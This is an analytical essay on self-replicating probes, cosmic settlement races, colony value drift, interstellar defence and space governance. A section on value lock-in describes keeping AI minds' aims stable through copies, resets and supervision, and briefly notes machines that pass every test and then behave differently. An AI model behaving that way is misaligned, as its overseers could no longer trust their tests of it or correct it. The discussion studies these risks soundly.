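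Writers on AI risk now use the grabby model as well as Bostrom's totals. *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, from the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites the model to explain a scene in which an AI that has spread from Earth meets aliens hundreds of millions of years from now. That timing is within the model's range.

In *AI creation and the cosmic host*, Bostrom now argues that humanity is most likely not alone in the cosmos, by which he means all of existence, including any other universes. The others could be galactic civilizations, superintelligences, beings who are simulating our world, or a god. This could be true even if we see no other civilizations in the sky, and it gives no estimate of how many of the galaxies within our reach are already occupied.

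In March 2026 readers debated Bostrom's 2014 passage online. One pointed out that grabby aliens might leave humanity a much smaller share, and another suggested dividing by 1,000 or so. That is close to the most generous end of Hanson and colleagues' range, and the other end would mean dividing by about 200,000. Others thought 10<sup>85</sup> operations was far too low, citing the factor of 10<sup>30</sup> gained by waiting, which Bennett and colleagues dispute, and an upper limit of 1.35 × 10<sup>120</sup> operations based on work by the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman. On Ord's figures, delay loses about one galaxy every four months, though one reader wrote that every second of delay loses entire galaxies.

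Another reader objected to counting the endowment in human lives. Digital minds might be practically immortal, copy themselves at will, or belong to swarms in which no single member matters much. Step 5 of Bostrom's calculation converts operations into centuries of ordinary human experience, and there may be no sensible conversion rate for such minds. The estimate of 10<sup>85</sup> operations does not depend on that step, but it does not measure how good the future would be.

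## Whether the launcher's aims would last across the colonies

A launcher whose probes reached every available galaxy would still gain little if the colonies no longer shared its aims. The colonies' aims could change in three ways. Copying could introduce errors into a probe's instructions or machinery. If some colonies came to differ from the rest, those that multiplied fastest could crowd out the others, whatever they valued. Intelligent colonies could also change their aims on purpose, because they reconsidered them or a neighbour offered a bargain. Engineers know how to prevent nearly all errors in stored data, and selection has little effect when every copy is the same, but nobody yet knows how to stop a mind from changing its aims as it learns.

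### Copying the instructions

Suppose that a probe stores several copies of each bit of its instructions in separate places. Between one check and the next, every stored bit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping, which is far worse than ordinary computer memory. At each check, the probe compares the copies and resets them all to whatever value most of them have. With three copies, it gets a bit wrong only if at least two have flipped since the last check. The chance of that is

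3 × 0.001<sup>2</sup> × 0.999 + 0.001<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.000003.

| Copies of each bit | Chance that most are wrong at one check | Wrong bits expected in instructions of 10<sup>15</sup> bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 trillion |
| 3 | 3 in a million | 3 billion |
| 9 | 1.3 × 10<sup>−13</sup> | about 125 |
| 31 | 3 × 10<sup>−40</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>−25</sup> |

With 31 copies, the chance of even one wrong bit across 100 billion probes, each making a billion checks, would be about 3 in 100,000. All 31 copies would fit in less than a millionth of a gram of the diamond memory that Armstrong and Sandberg considered.

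Voting among copies works only if their errors are independent. *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) gives the example of a meteor that hits a computer and damages every bit at once. Keeping copies in other places guards against this. The checks must also happen while most copies are still correct, which is a problem for a probe that lies inert between galaxies for a billion years. If radiation has scrambled nearly half the bits by the time the probe restarts, extra copies hardly help.

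Sagan and Newman feared that one bad copy among billions could replicate uncontrollably. Wiley replies in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* that billions is not a large number by biological standards. Filling the galaxy takes about 100 billion replications, one for each star. A human body goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never get cancer. He concludes that even if engineers did no better than evolution, the risk of a cancerous probe would be about a 100,000th of one person's risk of cancer. This is a fair answer on the number of replications, but a runaway probe, unlike a cancer, would not die with its host.

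### Errors in the machinery

Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that small inaccuracies in cutting, welding and weighing would build up from one generation of probes to the next, even if the software never changed. He takes the idea from ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins. Ribosomes are themselves partly made of protein, so inaccurate ribosomes build worse ones. If ribosomes are accurate enough, the error rate stabilises. Otherwise, each generation is worse than the last until the cell can no longer make working proteins, which biologists call an error catastrophe.

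Kowald's model gives the *n*th generation of probes a level of function *S* and a copying time *T*:

*S*(*n*) = *q*<sup>*n*</sup>,  *T*(*n*) = *k* / (*S*(*n*) − *S*<sub>d</sub>).

He sets *q* at 0.95, so each generation loses 5 per cent of its function, and *S*<sub>d</sub> at 0.1, the level at which copying stops. With *k* at 425, the first generation takes 500 years to copy itself. The 20th takes about 1,600 years and the 40th about 15,000. After 45 generations, no probe can make another. If stars are five light years apart and probes travel at a hundredth of the speed of light, the probes cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years and the next 100 in 114,000 years. They never get beyond 225 light years.

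The breakdown follows from the assumption that losses always compound. If each factory passes on only half of its inaccuracy to the next, and each adds 5 per cent of its own, the total never exceeds 10 per cent. Such correction does not require a perfect tool to copy from. Machinists, for instance, can make flat plates by grinding three rougher ones against each other in turn.

Kowald grants that engineers could build a probe that lasts, as evolution has done with cells. He argues that they would not want to, because the extra quality checks needed for accuracy would make the probe bigger and slower to copy. Its builders would live for a few thousand years at most, so they would care mainly about results from nearby stars. He therefore thinks any sensible design would eventually fail.

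This may describe a science agency with a tight budget, but it doesn't describe people who want to settle the reachable universe, and Kowald's explanation of the empty sky works only if no civilization ever contains such people. Direct flights also make his limit much less important. If almost every star is within three generations of home, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, even probes that lose 5 per cent of their function each generation still have 86 per cent after the third. In any case, an error catastrophe would reduce the number of colonies rather than change their aims.

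### Probes that eat probes

A copying error could threaten the launcher's aims more directly by producing a probe that works well but treats other probes as raw material. In 2005 Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested that such predators might keep replicating probes rare enough to explain why we see none. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, tested this with a simulation of 500 stars, using equations that biologists apply to animals. Let *R* be the number of ordinary probes at a star and *P* the number of predators, both in thousands, with time in millions of years. Apart from arrivals and departures, his basic case is

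d*R*/d*t* = 0.6*R*(1 − *R*/20) − 1.333*RP*

d*P*/d*t* = *PR* − *P*.

Without predators, each star could support 20,000 ordinary probes. With them, the two populations rise and fall about every nine million years and gradually settle down. At equilibrium, each star has about 1,000 ordinary probes and 430 predators. That is 95 per cent fewer ordinary probes than without predators, but still half a million across the 500 stars. When Forgan made travel between stars a million times rarer, the populations took 200 to 400 million years to settle, at similar totals. When he varied growth rates or resources from star to star, the populations kept oscillating, but ordinary probes still survived in large numbers. He concluded that predators do not explain the empty sky.

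Forgan's predators starve without prey, like foxes without rabbits. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, consider this unrealistic, because a mutant that learns to eat probes would probably still be able to mine asteroids. In their main example, with *x* originals and *y* mutants,

d*x*/d*t* = *x* − 0.5*xy* − 0.01*x*

d*y*/d*t* = 0.1*xy* − 0.2*y* + 0.95*y* + 0.01*x*.

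The term 0.95*y* is the mutants' growth from raw materials, and 0.01*x* is the rate at which originals turn into mutants. The mutants multiply even with nothing to hunt, because 0.95 is more than their death rate of 0.2. Once *y* passes 1.98, the originals disappear faster than they can replace themselves, so they die out. The mutants spread about as fast as the originals would have.

Both papers conclude that the galaxy would still be full of probes, which is what matters for the debate about aliens. The results are very different for the launcher, because the original probes survive in Forgan's model and disappear in the other. Chen and colleagues also advise against programming a probe to shut down when it no longer recognizes its own kind. They argue that linking recognition to feeding makes it more likely that one mutation will affect both and produce a predator that eats only the originals,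 which would slow the overall spread. This is good advice for a launcher who wants as many probes as possible of any kind, but one who wants particular aims to survive has more reason to accept slower growth and include the shutdown mechanism.

Wiley doubts that predators could catch the originals. Predators can attack only where probes stop, they also have to stop to copy themselves, and the originals are leaving in every direction. But the galaxy is finite, as he acknowledges, and this protection ends when the originals run out of new stars.

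All of this depends on mutants arising and having time to take over. Suppose one probe in 100 billion has a change that lets it multiply 1 per cent faster in each generation. Its descendants would need about 2,500 generations to equal the rest in number. Crossing the galaxy in Hanson's short hops takes 10,000 generations, which is more than enough. With only three generations, the mutant would have to multiply about 4,600 times as fast as its rivals in each generation. Accurate copying and direct flights, which involve fewer generations, therefore protect a launcher's aims fairly well against accidental changes.

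### Minds that keep their aims

Wiley suggests that if we cannot imagine a group of wise and brilliant humans turning into a cancer, we should not expect highly intelligent probes to do so. But such a group might well change its mind. The more a probe can think for itself, the better it can both spot a faulty copy and reconsider what it was sent to do.

In 2021 the writer of Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* admitted that he had no in-depth technical report to support his claim that advanced AI could keep a society stable for billions of years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman supplied one the following year, and the research organization Forethought released it again in 2023. They assume artificial general intelligence, or AGI, by which they mean AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. An institution that wanted to keep its values could then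 take these steps:

1. Store the founding values as a complete mind instead of a set of written rules. We cannot ask the authors of the Bible what they think of a new technology, but later generations could ask a stored mind.
2. Keep copies in many places, and use error correction to keep them identical.
3. When a difficult case comes up, start several fresh copies of the original mind, give them the evidence in different orders, and let them discuss it.
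4. Return working minds to a tested state often, and have supervisors who have not seen the same material check what they do.
5. Avoid any question on which the copies go on disagreeing.

The argument combines claims about engineering with claims about minds, and they are not equally secure.

| Premise | Kind of claim | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Error correction can keep a description of the values intact | Engineering | Damage to most of the copies at once |
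| Copies in many places can survive natural disasters | Engineering | A physical event on a cosmic scale |
| A dominant institution can stop anyone who might overthrow it | Engineering and politics | Rivals out of its reach, such as aliens |
| Designers can give a machine the values they intend | Minds | Machines that pass every test and then behave differently |
| A machine that keeps learning can keep those values | Minds | Values that shift as the machine's concepts change |
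| Fresh copies would judge a new case as the founders would have wished | Minds | Verdicts that depend on which argument a copy hears first |

Finnveden and colleagues rank the premises in much the same way, considering the arguments about storage and outside disruption solid and the ones about minds less certain. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, though they do not say that anyone will build such a society.

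Comparing many copies is a good way to catch random drift, but it may miss changes caused by an argument, because identical minds are likely to find the same arguments persuasive. To catch such changes, a less informed copy can review a better informed copy's reasoning and object. A very cautious institution could also stop philosophical inquiry, or even technological progress. That would preserve the values by preventing anyone from finding out whether they were mistaken. Frequently resetting the minds would be a serious wrong if they can suffer, though this might not stop an unscrupulous launcher.

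Under the plan, each distant colony can carry its own copy of the founding mind and needs no orders from home. If two colonies have developed different habits by the time they meet, they can settle the difference by a procedure both have carried from the start. But the plan's protection against rebels assumes an institution that already dominates everyone within reach, and that institution would have to stop unauthorized groups from leaving for space. A faction that launches one probe while its rivals prepare their own is in a much weaker position than such an institution.

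### Colonies that fear one another

Other writers assume that the colonists will change a great deal. Torres (2018), in the Nautilus magazine article *Why we should think twice about colonizing space*, argues that settling space could make humanity's annihilation more likely. The argument draws on *Dark Skies*, a then-forthcoming book by the political scientist Daniel Deudney. Natural selection and deliberate redesign would turn separated settlers into different species with different religions, languages and emotions. They would find each other hard to understand, and some might doubt that others were conscious.

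Distrust would then lead to what international relations scholars call a security dilemma. One colony arms itself for defence, its neighbour cannot tell this from preparation for an attack, and both keep arming even if neither wants a war. A government with a monopoly on force can break this cycle on Earth, but it could not respond in time across space. If a ship left for a planet 20 light years away at a quarter of the speed of light, people at home would wait about a century to hear that it had arrived.

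Torres also doubts that threats of retaliation would keep the peace. There might be billions of species, so the victim of an attack might not know whom to punish. Defences often lag behind weapons, and a colony that fears a future attack has a reason to strike first. In a longer paper in the journal *Futures*, Torres concluded that every second of delay in settling space is desirable, whereas Bostrom had complained that delay is wasteful.

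In the blog post *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018), the philosopher John Danaher points out that if no government can keep the peace among colonies, a catastrophic war remains possible but not necessarily likely. He thinks isolation would make war less likely, because colonies that share no resources and rarely communicate have much less to fight about than people crowded together on one planet.

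Ćirković, whose estimate of astronomical waste was larger than Bostrom's, replied to the *Futures* paper in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (Ćirković 2018). He objects that Torres treats very different distances alike. Messages take minutes or hours within the Solar System. They take years or decades to reach nearby stars, which he compares to the delays that ancient empires managed. Delays become as long as the argument requires only across a galaxy or between galaxies.

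He also thinks interstellar war would rarely be worthwhile. Defenders would have an enormous advantage in supplies and information, and if they were losing, they could destroy whatever the attackers had come for. Billions of undefended stars would be easier targets. A weapon that destroyed the Milky Way by pulling all its stars apart would need about 6 × 10<sup>50</sup> joules, the energy in the mass of more than 3,000 Suns, and at least ten million years.

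These are good reasons to doubt that colonies would fight over resources, but his claim that they would lack the motive for war is less convincing. He argues that aggression comes from natural selection and that minds no longer shaped by biology would lose it. But the security dilemma requires only fear, and a colony with no aggression could still reason that its neighbour might attack. Elsewhere in the reply, he relies on selection himself. He writes that an AI that wanted to make as many spaceships as possible would easily defeat one that wanted to make paperclips, and that the first AI's values would fill the universe. If so, a launcher whose aims do nothing to help a colony spread has good reason to worry that those aims would not last.

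Ćirković accepts that settling space will make its settlers more diverse, and he welcomes it. He thinks the same diversity would develop on Earth, where enemies are closer together, and that only repression could prevent it. He and Torres both expect settlers to diverge, but they disagree about whether divergence leads to war. Finnveden and colleagues do not expect divergence, because they are considering copied machines rather than evolving settlers. Whether the colonies would keep the launcher's aims therefore depends partly on who or what the probes create when they land.

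### Competition, bargains and defence

Colonies that keep their aims may still be unable to act on them. Assadi illustrates this with the rise of farming. Early farmers were less well fed and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but the same land supported more of them, so they usually won when the two groups fought over it. Over thousands of years nearly everyone came to live by farming, although probably few people would have chosen that outcome. Competition can also change what people value, and they would then base any later decision about the future on the changed values.

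Assadi doubts that anything but a world government, strong coordination or strong defence could prevent such outcomes. If nothing else can, the chance that competition determines the future is at least the chance that all three are missing. Someone who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of no world government, a 60 per cent chance that coordination would then fail, and a 50 per cent chance that defence would then be weak should put the chance of such a future at 15 per cent or more. Assadi does not argue for particular figures, but wants to show that only someone very confident about at least one of the three can dismiss the possibility.

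Coordination between colonies would probably involve bargains. If two colonies agree that one has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, both could do better by dividing the disputed stars 60 to 40 instead of fighting. But the stronger colony could use its gains to demand more later. Assadi considers a machine that both sides build to enforce the deal, but each would have to trust that the other had not tampered with it. Tampering can be hard to detect. In a 2015 programming contest, contestants had to write software for inspecting nuclear warheads that looked trustworthy but was not, and the winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead. Even if a bargain held, the launcher would get only part of what it sent the colony to achieve.

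A colony with a strong defence would not need such bargains. The people of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean kept their way of life partly because, for a long time, farmers could not easily reach them by sea. Assadi adds that groups of galaxies may gain the same protection once the universe's expansion has cut them off from each other.

Strong defence would also protect colonies that had abandoned the launcher's aims. If 1 per cent of colonies changed their values and no colony could conquer another, the launcher would permanently lose 1 per cent of the endowment. If attack were easier than defence, loyal colonies might win back the lost ones, but a single disloyal colony might also conquer all the others.

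### What a launcher would have to control

The launcher must first decide whether the colonies' aims may change. If the aims are fixed, any mistake in them is repeated wherever a probe lands. If the probe accepts amendments from home, the launcher can keep revising the aims after launch. On a flight of a million light years at 99 per cent of the speed of light, a radio message sent up to 10,000 years after the launch would still arrive before the probe. But the colonies would then obey whoever controlled the transmitter, who after 10,000 years might no longer be on the launcher's side.

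Finnveden and colleagues suggest a compromise, an institution that resists every change except those made by an approved method such as a vote or a period of moral reflection. The launcher would have to choose the method and make sure colonies could not alter it by other means. Each new replicator would need to pass a comparison with the original before it could operate, and each colony would need a way to stop its members from building replicators that skipped the test.

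Even if the launcher's colonies copied their instructions faithfully, a rival's colonies could force them to compete or bargain. The launcher would therefore need a defence that rivals could not break, an agreement with them, or enough power to keep them from launching. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution without competitors could solve the hardest part, giving machines the right values, because it could use slow and wasteful methods to test them. A launcher racing to be first would not have time to test them as carefully.

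## Whether the first launch would settle the future

A race to launch makes sense only if the winner keeps what it wins. Later readers of Hanson, Bostrom, Armstrong and Sandberg put together an argument that whoever launches the first working von Neumann probe permanently decides who will own the reachable universe. The argument needs six premises, which come from different authors.

| Premise | Who supplied it | What they concluded about a first launch |
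|---|---|---|
| Launching is cheap and quick | Tipler; Armstrong and Sandberg | If humans could nearly do it, older aliens should have done it already |
| Probes can reach nearly everything | Armstrong and Sandberg; Bostrom in 2014 | Bostrom thought a superintelligent AI without rivals could begin with one probe |
| Latecomers cannot catch up | Armstrong and Sandberg, in a remark on first-mover advantage | A civilization gains by starting a billion years before another |
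| Settlers can hold the systems they occupy | Hanson | Leaving too early is risky, because richer expeditions may follow |
| The colonies keep the launcher's aims | Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman | None; they had in mind an institution that already dominates everyone within reach |
| No rival is already there | Bostrom, from the empty sky | It is "conceivable" that choices made this century will have extensive consequences |

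*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 Forethought paper by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, suggests that early launches could have permanent effects. The paper is about a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. It estimates that accelerating ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99 per cent of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun emits in a minute. It adds that star systems appear easier to defend than to attack. If so, the first to claim star systems could keep them indefinitely.

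The six premises are much less likely to be true together than any one of them is alone. If each has an 80 per cent chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all six are true is 26 per cent. The outcome also depends on which premise is false. If aliens hold most of the galaxies, fewer are available, but the first launcher may still get them, whereas if latecomers can catch up, someone else gets them.

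### When a later launch arrives first

Suppose that one group launches a probe at speed *v*<sub>1</sub> towards a target at distance *d*, and a rival later launches a faster one at speed *v*<sub>2</sub>. The rival still arrives first if it leaves within

*d*(1/*v*<sub>1</sub> − 1/*v*<sub>2</sub>)

of the first launch. Take a galaxy 2.5 million light years away, about the distance of Andromeda. If the first probe travels at half the speed of light, a rival at 0.99*c* can leave 2.47 million years later and still win. If the first probe travels at 0.99*c*, a rival at 0.999*c* has only about 22,750 years.

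A faster probe takes more energy to launch, mainly because it needs more fuel to stop. If it brakes with an antimatter rocket whose exhaust leaves at 0.58*c*, a probe travelling at 0.999*c* has to set out with about seven times the mass and 26 times the kinetic energy of one travelling at 0.99*c*. For Armstrong and Sandberg's antimatter design, collecting the energy for all the launches would then take two and a half days instead of 2.3 hours. A rival with thousands of years to spare could easily wait that long.

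The table gives the lead a probe would need to be beyond the reach of any pursuer, even one travelling at almost the speed of light. The figures do not account for dust or the expansion of space.

| Destination | First probe at 0.5*c* | At 0.8*c* | At 0.99*c* | At 0.999*c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest star (4.2 light years) | 4.2 years | 1 year | 15 days | 1.5 days |
| 100 light years | 100 years | 25 years | 1 year | 5 weeks |
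| 100,000 light years | 100,000 years | 25,000 years | 1,000 years | 100 years |
| 2.5 million light years | 2.5 million years | 625,000 years | 25,000 years | 2,500 years |
| 1 billion light years | 1 billion years | 250 million years | 10 million years | 1 million years |

A lead of a few years is enough to win the nearest stars. A lead of a century, enormous in a technological race on Earth, secures the Milky Way only if the first probes travel at 0.999*c*, and even then it secures no large galaxy beyond. If the first probes travel at half the speed of light and a rival's follow a century later at 0.99*c*, the first launcher wins only the stars within about 100 light years, roughly 17,000 of the Milky Way's 250 billion.

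The expansion of the universe puts a slow launcher at a further disadvantage. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, probes that start at 0.5*c* and then coast can reach 116 million galaxies, and those that start at 0.99*c* can reach 4.13 billion. However early they leave, the slower probes cannot reach about 97 per cent of the galaxies within reach of the faster ones.

### A race between two launchers

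Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, asked how a civilization should spend its resources if it wants to settle as much of the universe as possible, as fast as possible, and what happens when two groups from the same place compete. He assumed that both have mature technology and can turn matter entirely into energy. A group with a mass *R* makes a fraction *f* of it into probes and uses the rest to launch them. Sharing the energy equally among the probes gives

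*γ* = 1/*f* and *v* = *c*√(1 − *f*<sup>2</sup>).

If half the mass goes into probes, they travel at 0.87*c*. If a tenth does, they travel at 0.995*c*.

A group with no competitors can save energy by sending slower probes to nearer targets, so that every probe arrives at the same time. The group can then use 42 per cent of the resources for probes, even if the outermost ones travel at almost the speed of light. (Sandberg gives 27 per cent, but his formula for the total energy gives 42.) In a race, sending slower probes to nearby stars is dangerous because they are the easiest to overtake.

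When two groups start together and each can see what the other is doing, the one with more resources reaches every target first, because it can send the same probes to the same places and give each one more energy. If the probes for all the targets have a total mass *M*, and the groups have resources of 2*M* and 4*M*, their probes travel at 0.87*c* and 0.97*c* respectively. They reach a galaxy 2.5 million light years away about 300,000 years apart.

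The poorer group could give up half its targets and match the richer group's speed at the rest. If it gave up three quarters, it would win the remaining quarter, unless the richer group found out and concentrated its own energy there too. Sandberg therefore expects secrecy and unpredictable targeting to matter a lot.

Probes may also have a top speed, however much energy is available. At very high speeds, the thin gas between the stars hits a probe like a proton beam. He calculates that a cube one metre across would reach the melting point of iron at about 0.997*c*, while a long cylinder with a front face of one square centimetre could survive up to about 0.99995*c*. Gas is much thinner between galaxies, so the limit there would be higher. Once both groups reach the limit, chance decides who wins the race. Each extra probe improves a group's odds, so it can be worth launching probes that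 will probably fail.

The model gives little support to the idea that the earliest launch wins. Over a billion light years, a probe faster by one billionth of the speed of light is worth waiting a year for. Two rational rivals would therefore wait until their technology stopped improving, and then the richer one would win. The poorer group can foresee this, so it has a reason to launch early and in secret.

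Nearby stars are especially valuable in such a race because a group can use their resources to launch faster probes at more distant ones. In Sandberg's example, a group with four fifths of the Solar System's resources sends probes at 0.83*c* to a target 200 light years away, and they arrive after 240 years. Its rival's probes can reach only 0.55*c* and would take 361 years. If the rival first takes over nearby stars and launches from there, it can arrive after 214 years. To win, it has to gather resources for at least seven years but no more than 40.

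This example ignores the time needed to put a new star system to use, which Armstrong and Sandberg had estimated at about 40 years. With that delay included, the rival would lose this race, though over millions of light years the delay would make no difference. The richer group could also have prevented the manoeuvre by taking the nearby stars first.

### How much a race would burn

Hanson's title, "Burning the Cosmic Commons", suggested that a race to colonise space would waste shared resources. Armstrong and Sandberg replied that direct flights involve too few generations for selection to favour waste. Sandberg conceded that their 2013 design did not aim for the highest speed, so competition at home could still push launchers to use more resources to go faster. He therefore calculated how many resources higher speeds could require.

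The energy needed for a given number of probes is proportional to *γ* − 1, and the resources a group can gather rise with the cube of the distance it gathers them from. To go from a *γ* of 2 to a *γ* of 100 million, which is probably far more than any probe could survive, a group would need to gather resources from a region only 464 times as wide. At a *γ* of 3.7, one solar mass is enough to send 540 billion tons of probes to each of 10<sup>15</sup> stars, about the number in a supercluster by his estimate.

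Sandberg concluded that powering the expansion would use a very small part of the resources it could reach. Launchers would have a reason to use far more only if they needed huge numbers of spares to get through a dangerous region, or if they had reached the top speed and were sending extra probes for a small added chance of winning. This answers Hanson better than the generations argument does, because it still works when the competition happens before launch.

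He thought settlement could still do harm, because once colonies are too far apart to coordinate, bad rules or a lack of rules could lead to conflicts that waste a great deal. He put the possible loss from using resources too early at a factor of 10<sup>30</sup>. That figure depends on the benefit of waiting for a colder universe, which Bennett and colleagues dispute, but a war would destroy useful matter whether or not they are right.

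His model also assumes that nobody can take a settled system by force because, as Ćirković also argued, the owner could destroy everything in it first. This threat deters invaders who want the resources, but not those who want the owner gone.

### Attack and defence

The podcast host Rob Wiblin presents an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge of a war between neighbouring galaxies, each home to a mature civilization that uses the energy of all its stars. In Millidge's analysis, the defender has the advantage because the attacker must cross an enormous distance and act on very old information.

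A laser beam arrives without warning, and one of 10<sup>35</sup> watts could blow the Earth apart in about two thousandths of a second. But if the attacker and target are in galaxies 2.5 million light years apart, the attacker's picture of the target is five million years old by the time the beam lands. A habitat that had meanwhile changed its speed by one metre per second could be 160 billion kilometres from where the beam was aimed, about a thousand times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Planets and stars on predictable paths are much easier to hit, so a cautious civilization would spread its people over billions of moving habitats.

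Laser beams also spread out as they travel. An unsigned critique of Millidge's essay, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, gives the radius of the spot as 1.22*λL*/*D*, where *λ* is the wavelength, *L* the distance and *D* the width of the mirror. Infrared light with a wavelength of a thousandth of a millimetre, sent from a mirror 1,000 km across, would cover a circle with a radius of 29 million kilometres by the time it reached the other galaxy. To keep the radius down to 300 km, the attacker would need mirrors working together across nearly 100 million kilometres. The critique puts the required width at least a thousand times higher, which is an overestimate for this wavelength. A civilization able to build Dyson swarms might manage the smaller array, so diffraction makes such an attack harder without ruling it out.

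Fast projectiles can steer towards a moving target, but they arrive after the light from their own launch. At 0.9*c*, a projectile from a galaxy 2.5 million light years away gives the defender up to 280,000 years of warning. The defender can use a laser to blind its sensors and push it slightly off course, without having to destroy it. An objection in the critique is that this takes a lot of energy, because giving a million-ton projectile a sideways speed of 25 metres per second might take 10<sup>20</sup> joules. But launching it at 0.9*c* takes more than 10<sup>26</sup> joules, so the attacker uses about a million times as much energy as the defender.

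Invasion ships have to slow down, which would make them visible for thousands of years, and they arrive where the defender already has all its industry. Wiblin concludes that a prepared galaxy would be extremely hard to conquer, and that whoever takes a galaxy first will probably keep it. In his view, a land grab lasting a few million years would determine how nearly all resources are allocated in the long run. Probes could reach nearby galaxies in that time, but would need billions of years to reach the most distant ones within range.

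Colonies around neighbouring stars are in more danger from each other than colonies in different galaxies are. Between neighbouring stars, the same 1,000 km mirror would keep its beam within about 50 km of the target's centre, and the attacker's information would be only eight years out of date. The Sun gives off enough energy in about a week to break up the Earth. A planet could not escape, but a moving habitat could, because changing its velocity by one metre per second would carry it more than 250,000 km from its expected position in eight years.

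Early colonies are also weak. The analysis compares two mature civilizations of roughly equal strength, which, according to the critique, makes a stalemate almost inevitable. A newly landed 30-gram replicator has no network of sensors and lasers, and it must survive long enough to build its defences. If a colony first sees a projectile when it is one light hour away, it has less than seven minutes left at 0.9*c* and 36 seconds at 0.99*c*, because the projectile follows so closely behind its own light.

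Even a secure colony holds only the places it has reached. Suppose two groups send equally fast probes to the same galaxy a century apart. When the second probe lands, the first one's descendants will have spread at most 100 light years from where it landed. The latecomers can settle almost anywhere else, and if defence is easy, the first arrivals cannot drive them out. The two groups would then split the galaxy roughly equally.

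To keep latecomers out, the first group would need a landing site within 100 light years of every star. That means at least 250,000 sites in a galaxy the size of the Milky Way, whereas Armstrong and Sandberg planned to send two fusion probes to each galaxy. By their figures, collecting the energy to launch that many probes would take about 85 years instead of six hours, which would use up most of a century's head start. Strong defence therefore makes early settlements permanent, but it secures a whole region for the first launcher only if that launcher has already filled it.

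### Winning before anyone leaves

If the richer side wins the race to the stars, the decisive competition may take place within the Solar System. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that industry in space could become far larger than industry on Earth, which receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. A country or company that seized the Solar System's resources first could turn a temporary technical lead into lasting dominance without fighting anyone. They compare this with Russia, which used its military advantages to expand its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900 and is still powerful largely because of that land.

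*3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the EA Forum, separates competition on Earth from competition in the Solar System and between the stars. One reader thought that whoever starts a Dyson swarm first would probably gain a decisive advantage, unless advanced AI had already settled the matter, and that this might be only 10 to 35 years away. Another reader was less convinced, because the underlying economic argument shows that someone who starts with more than half of all resources and refuses to trade can gain a growing share on Earth just as well as in space. This reader also doubted that one power could stay dominant forever if it had to send energy over planetary distances and protect its machines from radiation.

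Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), also by MacAskill, describes how a small lead might become permanent. A government that can secure itself for ten years might use that time to prepare for another twenty, and those twenty to prepare for another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Widespread settlement of defensible star systems would then lock in the distribution of power at the time. The strongest groups would keep their power indefinitely if star systems went to whoever found them, as would the richest if the systems were auctioned. Later trade could change who held what, but the outcome would still depend heavily on who owned what at the start.

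This claim is more plausible than the one about the first launch, because it requires only that early settlement lasts and it allows several groups to share the result. But MacAskill assumes that star systems are easy to defend, and that assumption is weakest for new colonies around neighbouring stars, which is what the settlers would have at first.

### Agreeing on rules first

The best reason to agree on rules before any launch is that later agreements may be impossible to enforce. In the interview *Where are the aliens?* (Wiblin and Harris 2018), Sandberg noted that a light signal can travel between any two living humans within a seventh of a second. Once their descendants have dispersed too far to coordinate, nobody can bring them back to negotiate. He suggested working out before they disperse what should be true for all of them. He also urged particular care with anything self-replicating,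 because mistakes in it spread.

MacAskill proposes several restrictions in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025). Governments could ban the use of certain space resources for a time, or require international approval for it. They could also agree now on restrictions that would take effect later, for example when the space economy reaches 1 per cent the size of the Earth's. A new treaty or national law could make travel beyond the Solar System conditional on international agreement, or allow it only for verified scientific purposes. He thinks negotiators might accept such a clause without much resistance, since hardly anyone expects to need it soon.

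The present default, in his words, is "seizers keepers". He thinks the world probably won't choose to delay settlement, and that it may begin only a few years after governments start to take it seriously. He therefore also wants people to work out how to allocate star systems, though he admits that he doesn't know the answer. Equal shares for everyone alive would ignore future generations and digital minds, and would leave open what owners may do with their stars, such as whether they may create beings who suffer.

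Rules made in a hurry could be bad and still last. Hanson also expects a future world government to be tempted to ban interstellar colonization, and a temporary delay would be a convenient way to start. MacAskill's remedy is for major laws to expire after perhaps 20 years unless legislators renew them. He cites Intelsat, the international satellite project, whose members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought them into force four years later. An expiry date is useful only if those who benefit from the law cannot renew it on their own.

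Enforcement is the harder problem. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* reports that the cost of reaching space fell from roughly 50,000 dollars per kilogram on the Space Shuttle to less than 1,500 on the Falcon Heavy, and that SpaceX aims for about 10. As launches get cheaper, inspectors would have more groups to watch. A project to settle billions of galaxies would need a large and visible source of power, but as Tipler argued, one small, slow probe might be enough to start a colony. Inspectors could therefore probably detect such a project more easily than the launch of a single probe.

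A group that waits alone takes a risk that Bostrom's 2003 comparison leaves out. Suppose that waiting raises the chance of a successful settlement by Δ, but that there is a chance *q* that a rival launches in the meantime and takes everything. If the rival's future would be worth a fraction *x* of the group's own, and success is otherwise nearly certain, waiting is worthwhile only if Δ is greater than

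*q*(1 − *x*).

If waiting carries a 5 per cent chance of losing to a rival whose future would be half as good, it must raise the chance of success by more than 2.5 percentage points to be worthwhile. If the rival's future would be 90 per cent as good, the threshold falls to half a point. The physical loss from a decade's delay, perhaps a billionth of the total, hardly affects either figure.

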